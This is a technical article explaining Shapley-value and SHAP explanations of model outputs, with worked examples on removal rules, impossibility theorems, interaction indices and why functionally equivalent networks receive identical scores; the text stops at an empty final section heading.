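# Limits of Shapley-value explanations for understanding how a model computes its output

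## Shapley values, SHAP and the inside of a neural network

A Shapley-value explanation takes one output of a machine-learning model, such as a predicted risk of loan default, and divides it among the model's inputs. Each input gets a score, positive if the input's presence raises the output on average and negative if it lowers it. The idea comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share the gains of cooperation. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known family of tools that applies it to models.

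Someone who wants to understand a model's output may be asking which inputs mattered and how much, or how the model computed the output from those inputs. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant. Scores might show that her low income counted heavily against her and that her age hardly counted. How the model used her income is a separate question. It might have compared her income with the sum she asked for, checked it against a threshold, or combined it with her savings into an estimate of wealth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The survey largely leaves out mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

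### Sharing a joint gain

Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, wanted to put a number on what a game is worth to each player when the players can gain by working together. This is difficult because a joint gain has no obvious owner. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later illustrated the difficulty with a market in which each trader owns either one right glove or one left glove. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing. Two traders with right gloves and one with a left glove can together earn one dollar. If the owner of the left glove leaves, the other two earn nothing. If one owner of a right glove leaves, the remaining two can still earn the dollar, yet without any right glove there would be no pair to sell.

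Shapley imagined the players arriving in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and credited each with what they add on arrival, on average. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar unless she comes first, so her share is 2/3. An owner of a right glove adds a dollar only if she arrives second, after the owner of the left glove. This happens in one of the six orders, so each right-glove owner's share is 1/6.

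For the general case we need a value function, v(S), which gives what a set S of players can earn by themselves. Game theorists call such a set a coalition. The Shapley value of player i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, including the empty one. Here n is the number of players and |S| the number of players in S. The right-hand bracket is what i adds on joining S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those who come before, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come after, and n! orders in all. The number of coalitions doubles with every extra player, and so the exact sum soon becomes expensive.

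Random arrival is a convenient way to calculate the value, but the argument for using it rests on axioms. Textbooks usually give four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: when the same players take part in two games, a player's share of the two games combined is the sum of that player's shares in each.

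Shapley counted three axioms (symmetry, efficiency and additivity), while later texts such as *Advances in Value Theory* list the null player separately. The formula above is the only rule that satisfies them all. The axioms are all conditions on v, and none concerns where v came from. This matters a great deal when the "game" is a model, but hardly at all in an actual game, where the rules settle what a coalition can earn.

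### A case to check by hand

A model that computes the logical AND takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and returns 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. In this example, each input is 1 half the time, independently of the other. We want to divide the output at (1,1) between the two inputs, which are the players. We remove an input by averaging the model's output over that input's two possible values.

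When neither input is known, the output is 1 in one of four cases, so v is 1/4. When only one input is known to be 1, the output depends on the other, so v is 1/2. When both are known to be 1, v is 1.

| Order of arrival | First input adds | Second input adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, then second | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Second, then first | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

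Each input gets 3/8. The scores add up to 3/4, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 1/4 when no inputs are known. For models, efficiency always means that the scores add up to the difference between v with every input present and v with none, since v is not usually zero for the empty coalition.

The axioms lead to the same answer without any orders of arrival. The rise of 3/4 consists of 1/4 that the first input brings whenever it is present, 1/4 that the second brings whenever it is present, and 1/4 that appears only when both are present. The second input is a null player for the first input's own quarter, so the first input gets all of that quarter. By symmetry, the two inputs split the joint quarter equally. By additivity, the first input's total is 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications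 using Game Theory*, proved that this method works for any number of inputs. It takes the amount that each coalition contributes beyond what its smaller coalitions contribute and divides it equally among the coalition's members. Each input's shares add up to its Shapley value.

### From games to models

According to the history in *Shapley Explanations*, an online review of these methods, statisticians had been averaging over orders since 1980 to divide the explained variance of a regression among its predictors, and only later made the connection to Shapley's work. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions to fix a fault in earlier methods, which hid one input at a time and observed how the prediction changed. The logical OR, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1, shows the fault. At the point (1,1), the result is still 1 when either value is hidden, so these methods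 wrongly rate both inputs as irrelevant. Averaging over all coalitions avoids the error. With neither value known, v is 3/4, and it rises to 1 as soon as either is known. The first input to arrive therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

In the 2009 version of their method, they trained a new model for every subset of inputs. In 2010 they instead kept a single trained model and averaged its output over the possible values of the hidden inputs, treating every value as equally likely. They estimated the Shapley values by sampling.

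*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP and a wider theory. Six existing methods, it pointed out, produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input that is present. One of the six was LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behavior near the input under study. Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that such explanations should have. Local accuracy requires the numbers to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its score does not go down. Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME weighted its samples by a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make the same sort of regression return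 Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

This theorem assumes a given way of representing an absent input to the model. Most models can't run with a gap in their input, so someone has to choose what to put there. A loan model, for example, needs some number in the income column.

### Three ways to remove an input

The values that stand in for removed inputs are the background. In the formulas below, f is the model, x the input under study, x_S the part of x that is present, and X a case drawn at random from the data. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, distinguish three rules:

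- Conditional removal: v(S) = E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ]. Average the model's output over those cases that agree with x on every input in S.
- Interventional removal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Keep the present inputs as they are and fill in the others from randomly drawn cases, whether or not the combination is a plausible one.
- Single-baseline removal: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). Fill in the others from one chosen reference input b, for instance a row of zeros.

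Interventional and single-baseline removal are closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat interventional scores as the average of single-baseline scores over randomly drawn baselines. The AND model illustrates this at (1,1). With (0,0) as the baseline, the output becomes 1 only when both inputs change to 1, so each gets 1/2. With (0,1), the second input is already 1, so the first gets the full credit of 1. With (1,0), the first gets 0, and with (1,1), the output doesn't change, so both get 0. The first input's average over the four baselines is (1/2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3/8, which matches its interventional score. The same input to the same model can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the baseline.

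Conditional and interventional removal agree when the inputs are independent, as they were in the AND example. Real data are seldom like that. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show what can happen otherwise with about the simplest model there is. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and returns x1. It ignores x2. In the data, though, x2 is always a copy of x1, and both are 1 half the time. At (1,1) the two rules give:

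| | Conditional | Interventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v with neither input present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v with x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| v with x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Score of x2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The two methods differ only in the row for x2 alone. Conditional removal uses the fact that x1 is 1 whenever x2 is 1, so the expected output is 1. Interventional removal sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 independently, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Conditional removal therefore gives half the credit to an input that the model never uses. It would also produce the same scores for a model that returned x2 and ignored x1.

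This only appears to violate the null-player axiom. The axiom applies to v, and x2 does change v under conditional removal. Janzing et al. and Sundararajan and Najmi both point out that the model f and the value function v are different functions, so a property of f need not carry over to v. Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that, because v can be constructed in so many ways, the uniqueness theorem is no longer a meaningful reason to trust any particular set of scores. Methodologists on both sides of the dispute seem to agree only in part, because the theorem still singles out one way to divide v, even though it doesn't determine which v to use.

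Researchers have disagreed about which rule to use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional removal, but because conditional averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to interventional removal. Marzouk and colleagues note that the popular programs KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers that go into the program. The numbers cause the output, regardless of how the attributes affect each other, so the way to test one number's effect is to set it and leave the others unchanged.

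*Shapley Explanations* illustrates the distinction with an applicant who may ask what would happen if she resubmitted her form with a higher income, or what would happen if she actually earned more. Earning more would probably also raise her savings, which are on the form too. Interventional removal suits the question about the form. Even conditional removal is not enough to answer the question about earning more, because a correlation between income and savings does not establish that one causes the other. *Shapley Explanations* also warns that "interventional" has a second use in this literature, for changes to the real attribute together with their causal consequences. In the SHAP literature, it usually means a change to the model's input only.

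Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional scores gave body mass index zero, while conditional scores gave it a share of the credit because it varies with waist circumference and the other inputs. That share is an error for someone who wants to know what the model does, but it could be a useful warning for someone who worries that a model has found a stand-in for an attribute it was never supposed to use.

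Chen and colleagues also tested the two rules on two tasks. In the first, they set hypothetical loan applicants' worst-scoring inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose the inputs by interventional score. This was largely to be expected, because in a model that adds up weighted inputs, moving an input to its average changes the sum by exactly its interventional score. In the second task, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked out a few genes from each correlated group and conditional removal spread the credit to other genes in the group.

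Both rules have drawbacks, and Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between them a "catch-22". Conditional removal requires a second model of how the inputs depend on each other, and errors in that model affect the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which the row being explained shares no value with any other row in the data. Any one input then identifies the row, so the first input added gets all the credit. On average, every input gets the same score, whatever the model does. Interventional removal runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. In the copied-input example, it needs the output at (1,0), which is not in the data. A model that returns x1 behaves sensibly there, but a trained network may not.

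I think the case for interventional removal is stronger for questions about the model itself, because it never assigns credit to an input that the model doesn't use.

### Inside a neural network

So far we have considered only the model's inputs and output. To explain how a network computes its output, we need names for a few of its parts.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with the input. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, from the first layer to the last.

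Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts a running sum for that token's position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the running sums and adds the result back to them. Adding does not overwrite the earlier contents, though a later layer can cancel part of them by adding the opposite.

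Each layer adds to the running sum through attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives that position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds the weighted mixture of their information to the running sum. A layer usually has many heads working in parallel. The MLP is a small network of ordinary units that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the running sum at the final position into logits, one raw score for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

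A forward pass produces many intermediate numbers, which researchers with access to the network can record or change. For the AND model, explaining the mechanism would mean identifying which activations represent each input and which operation combines them. Each input's Shapley value of 3/8 is calculated only from averages of the model's output.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the internal representations in a trained network and the operations on them that together produce an output, much as an engineer works out a program's logic from its compiled code. Researchers look for patterns of activation that represent a concept, and for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a particular task. They test a proposed explanation by removing or replacing an internal activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The term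 "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

The word "feature" causes confusion because the two fields use it differently. Lundberg and Lee use it for something the model receives, such as a column in a table or a patch of an image. In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is usually a pattern in the activations, which might represent a language, a place or a tone of voice and need not correspond to any single token in the text. "Input feature" and "internal feature" are safer terms. Without them, "the model relied on the feature for French" could mean either that the word "French" in the prompt had a high score or that a pattern inside the network was active, and evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

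## What the scores say about inputs and how inputs combine

Computing Shapley values only requires choosing a model's inputs and reading its outputs, so the same method works on a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial model whose owner keeps its internals secret. The method is well suited to checking whether a model gets good answers by relying on the wrong input, which is a common worry about trained models.

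### Text against pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question about it and answers in words, but it could often guess the answer without the picture. For example, it may call a banana yellow because bananas usually are, even when the one in the picture is not. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Shapley values to measure this tendency in nine models.

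Their players are the tokens of the question and patches of the image. They first put the question to the model without the image and recorded its answer probabilities, p_text. Then they hid players in many combinations and compared the resulting probabilities, p_S, with p_text. Their value function is

v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and p_∅ holds the model's answer probabilities when every player is hidden. A player with a positive score pulls the answer toward the one the model would give without looking. A player with a negative score pulls it away. To get one number per question, they took the average score of the words and subtracted a credit for image patches that pull away from the text-only answer.

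The models had to judge statements about pictures that defy common sense. When Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues sorted the 7,578 answers by this number, 96% of the lowest tenth were correct and only 15% of the highest tenth. Some of that gap comes from the design. The benchmark sets common sense against the picture, so the text-only answer tends to be wrong, and with two possible answers any move away from a wrong one is a move toward the right one. On two more ordinary benchmarks the number was a much weaker guide to the errors of the one model they report, Qwen3-VL-8B. The chance that a wrong answer had a higher number than a right one was about 63% and 64%, against 84% for the nine models on the common-sense benchmark. (Guessing would give 50%.)

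They also added the number to the training objective as a penalty. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points compared with otherwise identical training without the penalty, and seven of eight models improved. This result also comes from the common-sense benchmark, so the same reservation applies. The scores depend only on outputs, but the team also trained a second network to predict them quickly, and that network reads the model's activations.

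Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied only model outputs and also tested the effect of removing a whole part of the input. They gave six models multiple-choice questions about videos, 50 or 60 from each of four collections. Each video frame and each word was a player. They blacked out hidden frames, replaced hidden words with blank space, and used the logit of the correct option as v. They sampled 5,000 coalitions per question. They then summed the absolute scores separately for the frames, the words in the question and the words in the answer options, and divided each sum by the total. In five of the six models, the video's share was usually below a third.

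The results for one model, LLaVA-Video, on 50 questions with five options each, show both the use of such shares and their limits:

| Part of the input | Share of total score | Accuracy without that part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.15 | 46% |
| Question | 0.15 | 76% |
| Answer options | 0.70 | 14% |

The model got 72% of the questions right with all the inputs present. It still got nearly half right without the video, when chance would give 20%, and it did no worse without the question. These results matter to anyone planning to use the test as a measure of video understanding. The shares gave some reason to suspect the problem, since most of the weight lay on the answer options. But the video and the question had equal shares, even though the number of correct answers fell from 36 to 23 without the video and rose to 38 without the question. It took a direct test to find out how much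 the model's accuracy depended on each input.

### What one score allows us to infer

Even in a model with a single input, the input's score can be zero when changing it would change the output. Let the model be f(x) = x, with x uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the background. Because x is the only input, efficiency gives it the whole difference between the output and the average output. At x = 1/2, both are 1/2, so the score is zero, even though any change in x changes the output by the same amount.

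An input can also have a nonzero score when small changes to it have no effect. Suppose the output is 1 when x is above 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.1, so at x = 1/2 the score is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, although small changes in x don't change the output. A positive score also doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. At x = 0.6 the output is 0.8 and the average is 1/2, so x scores +0.3, but raising x would lower the output.

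People do draw these inferences. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Kumar and colleagues had already worked out small models whose exact scores run against intuition. Bilodeau and colleagues wanted a general result, and their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

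- Complete: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output minus its average over the background. This is efficiency under another name.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then input j gets the score it would get in the one-input model fⱼ.

In a model of this summed form, the two properties require input j's score to be fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. Interventional and single-baseline Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when inputs are correlated, as the score of 1/4 for the unused input in the copied-input model shows.

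The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output responds, for instance whether it rises or falls, when one input moves by at most some distance δ and the others stay fixed. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that the background contains some values farther away than δ. It also assumes that the user can't rule out too many models in advance. Whatever the model does within δ, the class of possible models must include ones that do the same there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition because a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero computes a function made of straight-line pieces.

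Under these assumptions, any behavior near the input is compatible with any score. In the one-input model, for example, we can keep f(x) = x between 0.4 and 0.6 and redraw the function as we like outside that interval, where 80% of the background lies. The output at 1/2 is still 1/2, and the score is 1/2 minus the average output. We can therefore raise the score by lowering the function outside the interval, or lower the score by raising the function there, without changing anything near 1/2.

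It follows that no rule for reading the scores can be reliable for all the models in the class. At x = 1/2, f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 − x both score zero. Suppose a user who sees a zero concludes "falling" with probability p. She is then right about the falling model with probability p and right about the rising model with probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1, just as they would if she had tossed a coin weighted to land on "falling" with probability p and never looked at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues state this in the language of statistical tests. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting a true hypothesis, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting a false one, and for complete and linear scores

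specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In this sense, "no better than random guessing" describes what can be guaranteed across a whole class of models, and the scores may still be informative about the networks people actually train. For that reason they also looked at averages. For curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, they proved that the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time for certain backgrounds.

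They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets: five tables (wine, credit approval, chess, protein location and abalone age) and three image collections. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They used these to determine whether raising the input was better than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at almost all of these tasks. On the tables, three methods that use only the model's behavior close to the input (the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient and LIME) sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

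The results for tables seem more telling to me than those for images. On images, the ground truth was defined for single pixels, but the experiment used a SHAP program that hides groups of pixels to save time, so a poor match is not surprising. Both tasks are also about small changes, which favors methods built for them. Still, the experiment shows that Shapley values are poorly suited to questions about small changes, because they compare the present output with outputs across the whole background. That comparison doesn't help a loan applicant who is wondering whether to raise her income a little.

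Their remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether a small change in income matters, one can change the income slightly and rerun the model, many times if necessary. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a finite number of random trials will detect any effect above a chosen size with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Many runs can be needed when several inputs may change together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, they calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a 1% effect of a 5% change more than 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Still, the method requires no more access to the model than SHAP does, and testing one input at a time usually takes little computation.

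### When an irrelevant input gets the higher score

Bilodeau and colleagues use continuous inputs and small changes. Huang and Marques-Silva make a similar criticism using logic, with inputs that take only a few values and changes of any size. Their article *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a college that uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree has three inputs: whether she is an honors student, whether she comes from an urban household, and which field she studies (humanities, arts or sciences). It predicts 1 for every honors student and 0 for other students, except those in the arts, for whom the prediction depends on whether the household is urban.

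The student to explain is an urban honors student in the sciences. Her prediction is 1, and it stays 1 whatever we do to her household or her field. Only her honors status matters. Here are her scores under two versions of the tree, which differ only in what they predict for arts students without honors:

| | Tree A | Tree B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction, non-urban arts student without honors | 4 | 2 |
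| Prediction, urban arts student without honors | 7 | 3 |
| Score of honors status | 0 | 0.28 |
| Score of urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Score of field | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In Tree A, the student's honors status alone determines her prediction, but it scores zero, while the other two inputs have nonzero scores. With no inputs present, the average prediction is 17/12, and adding her honors status lowers it to 1. With her field already present, the average is only 1/2, because science students without honors take up nothing, and adding her honors status raises it to 1. The score is zero because these increases and decreases cancel exactly over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Tree B treats her the same way, but there her honors status has the highest score.

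Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance in terms of sufficient sets. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. They checked all the non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs for conflicts between relevance and Shapley scores. The most common type of conflict on their list appeared in more than 99% of the functions, another type appeared in 1.9%, and the complete reversal seen in Tree A appeared in none. They proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that for every number of inputs from four upward, some Boolean function gives an irrelevant input the largest score in absolute value.

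The 99% figure is less serious than it sounds. For the logical OR at (1,0), the output is 1 because the first input is 1, and the second input is irrelevant by their definition. The second input's score of −1/8 is still correct, because when the first input is absent, a 0 in the second place lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2. The score measures a change in an average, while relevance is about what guarantees the output, so the two need not agree. Tree A is more worrying, because a user who ranks its inputs by score would overlook the only one that matters.

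Two of the critics soon narrowed the charge. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, argue that nothing is wrong with the Shapley value and that the whole fault lies in the value function. Their example is small enough to check. A model returns 1 if x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it returns 3/2 when x2 is 1 and −1/2 when x2 is 0. We explain the output at (1,1), first with the usual average and then with a value function that is 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the output and 0 if they are not:

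| | Average output | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v with neither input present | 3/4 | 0 |
| v with x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| v with x2 only | 5/4 | 0 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of x2 | 1/4 | 0 |

With sufficiency as the value function, an input scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues prove this in general, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires it of any value function used in explanation. Switching to a single baseline does not guarantee this. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 if x1 is 1 and twice x2 otherwise. At (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline, x1 again scores zero and x2 gets all the credit, even though x1 being 1 is enough to determine the output.

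Their diagnosis is right, and it agrees with what Sundararajan and Najmi said about the freedom to construct v. People often take a zero score to mean that changing that input alone, to any value, would leave the output unchanged, and with the repair this is true. But the repaired scores measure something different from the original ones. They are never negative, so they no longer show whether an input pushes the output up or down, and an input that nearly guarantees the output may get a score of zero. They are also harder to compute. For certain Boolean circuits, the average-based scores can be computed exactly and quickly, but computing the sufficiency-based scores is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

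The same paper offers a compromise that still takes an average, but of a yes-or-no result: whether the output stays the same. The standard SHAP program ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases from six small decision trees, while the modified program did so in none. Such misrankings can still occur with this value function, because using it amounts to explaining a Boolean model, and they occur with Boolean models too.

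### How inputs combine

Even a perfectly chosen score gives only one number per input, and some of what a model does can't be attributed to any single input. For example, suppose two models take the same two binary inputs, x1 and x2, which are independent and equal 1 half the time. One model computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. The other computes the average of x1 and (1 − x2). Both models return 1 at (1,0) and have an average output of 1/2.

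| | XOR | Average of x1 and (1 − x2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v with neither input present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v with x1 only | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| v with x2 only | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores of x1 and x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The averaging model and XOR have identical scores. In the averaging model, each input adds 1/4 whether or not the other is known. In XOR, neither input has any effect until the other is known, and each score of 1/4 is half of their joint effect. Someone who has only the output, the average and the two scores can't predict what either model will return when the inputs change. If both inputs change, XOR still returns 1 and the averaging model drops to 0. If only x1 changes, XOR drops to 0 and the averaging model to 1/2.

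An interaction index fills the gap by giving a number to a set of players, most often a pair. The basic quantity for players i and j is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which is what the two add to coalition S together, minus what each would add alone. With S empty, this is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 for XOR and 1 − 3/4 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 0 for the averaging model. So a single extra number separates them.

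With more than two players, the result depends on which others are present, and the indices differ in how they handle that. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages Δᵢⱼ(S) over all coalitions S without i and j. Its weights are those of the ordinary Shapley value with i and j arriving together as if they were one player. Other indices start from the quantity that Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided among the members of a coalition, the amount a coalition contributes beyond its smaller coalitions. Its usual name is the Möbius coefficient:

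m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over every S contained in T.

For a pair, this is Δᵢⱼ with S empty. The Shapley–Taylor index is of this kind. Its user chooses a maximum set size, called the order. The index gives smaller sets their Möbius coefficients and divides the remainder among sets of the maximum size.

Users commonly read a positive pair value as synergy (the two inputs are worth more together than apart) and a negative one as redundancy (each partly replaces the other). *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) tests that reading on three-way parity, a function that returns 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If even one input is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v is 1/2 for every coalition except the full one. At (1,1,1), v for the full coalition is 1. By symmetry, the three inputs share the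 increase of 1/2 equally, so each scores 1/6. No pair changes v by itself, so the entire increase comes from the three inputs jointly.

For the pair of the first two inputs, Δ is 0 without the third input and 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages the two cases to get 1/4. Aghilar and colleagues prove that the established pair indices fall into two groups on this function. One group returns zero for every pair and so shows nothing at pair level, and the other returns 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the input. Shapley–Taylor returns zero only if its order is at least three, so that the triple gets its own score. At order two, it splits the triple's 1/2 equally among the three pairs, giving each 1/6.

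| Index for parity at (1,1,1) | Each pair | The triple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Taylor, order three | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 1/6 | no value |
| Shapley interaction index, pairs only | 1/4 | no value |

The values of 1/4 are misleading because their sign only reflects whether the output is above or below its average. At (1,1,0) the parity is even, so the output is 0, and the same calculation gives every pair −1/4. By the usual reading, the inputs are synergistic at (1,1,1) and redundant at (1,1,0), even though the function combines the inputs in the same way at both points and no input can ever stand in for another.

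Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks to compute parity, with an unused fourth input added, and found the same pattern in the pair values. They limit the theorem to this one function, though its argument extends to functions whose effects all involve three or more inputs. Trained models usually have effects of every size, so a pair index will rarely fail this completely. It may still combine a real pair effect with part of an effect that involves more inputs, and readers can't tell from the pair value alone how much of each it contains.

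One proposal replaces the single signed number with three numbers per input, based on how much the prediction error falls when the input joins a coalition. The input's unique contribution is the smallest fall over all coalitions. Its redundancy is the fall when it joins the empty coalition minus the smallest fall, and its synergy is the largest fall minus the fall when it joins the empty coalition. Each input to three-way parity gets (0, 0, 1/2), which correctly shows pure synergy but not which inputs interact. An input to two-way XOR gets the same three numbers, so they can't distinguish an interacting pair from an interacting trio.

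### The complete list

Giving every coalition its own Möbius coefficient avoids such confusions altogether. For parity at (1,1,1), the eight coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set, 1/2 for the triple and 0 for the rest. For long inputs, the list is far too long to compute or read, so programs such as SPEX and ProxySPEX search for the few large coefficients instead.

The formula for the coefficients can be inverted by summing m(S) over every S contained in T, which gives v(T). With n players, the 2ⁿ coefficients and the 2ⁿ values of v therefore determine each other. A complete list of the interactions contains the same information as v, though it may be much easier to read, as it is for parity, where six of the eight coefficients are zero.

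How much information v contains depends on the inputs. With one continuous input, the complete list has two entries, the average output and the score. At x = 1/2, the functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 − x have the same two entries. With independent, evenly split binary inputs, v contains much more. In the parity example, v with the third input removed is the average of the outputs at (1,1,1) and (1,1,0). This average is 1/2 and the output at (1,1,1) is 1, so the output at (1,1,0) must be 0. The other outputs follow in the same way, so the eight coefficients determine the model's full truth table, which we already needed to compute v.

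## Why networks that compute the same function in different ways get the same scores

We can use a complete list of interactions to work out everything a small Boolean model returns, but not how it computes those outputs. One network might compute three-way parity by checking whether the first two inputs differ, then whether that result differs from the third input. Another might count the ones and check whether the count is odd. Both networks have the same truth table, so they have the same eight Möbius coefficients and the same three Shapley values.

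### The argument

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, however they are built. The argument that Shapley values can't tell such networks apart has three premises:

1. Shapley values depend on a network only through v. Apart from v, the formula contains only the number of players and the sizes of the coalitions.
2. v depends on the network only through its outputs on altered inputs. All three removal rules run the network with some values present and the others filled in from the background, then take the output or an average of outputs.
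3. Functionally equivalent networks give the same outputs on altered inputs, because they give the same outputs on all inputs.

If two networks compute the same function, and we use the same input, background and removal rule for both, then v(S) is the same for every coalition S, and the scores are identical. Any method of inferring a network's mechanism from its scores alone will therefore give the same result for both. If the networks work differently, that result is wrong for at least one of them.

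Two networks that compute the same function would get the same results even if we explained their outputs on every possible input, tried every background and computed every interaction index. XOR and the averaging model were easier to tell apart because they are different functions.

The argument covers only scores for inputs. When the players are neurons or attention heads, removing a player changes the network itself, and this can affect the output differently in networks that compute the same function.

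### What the scores leave out

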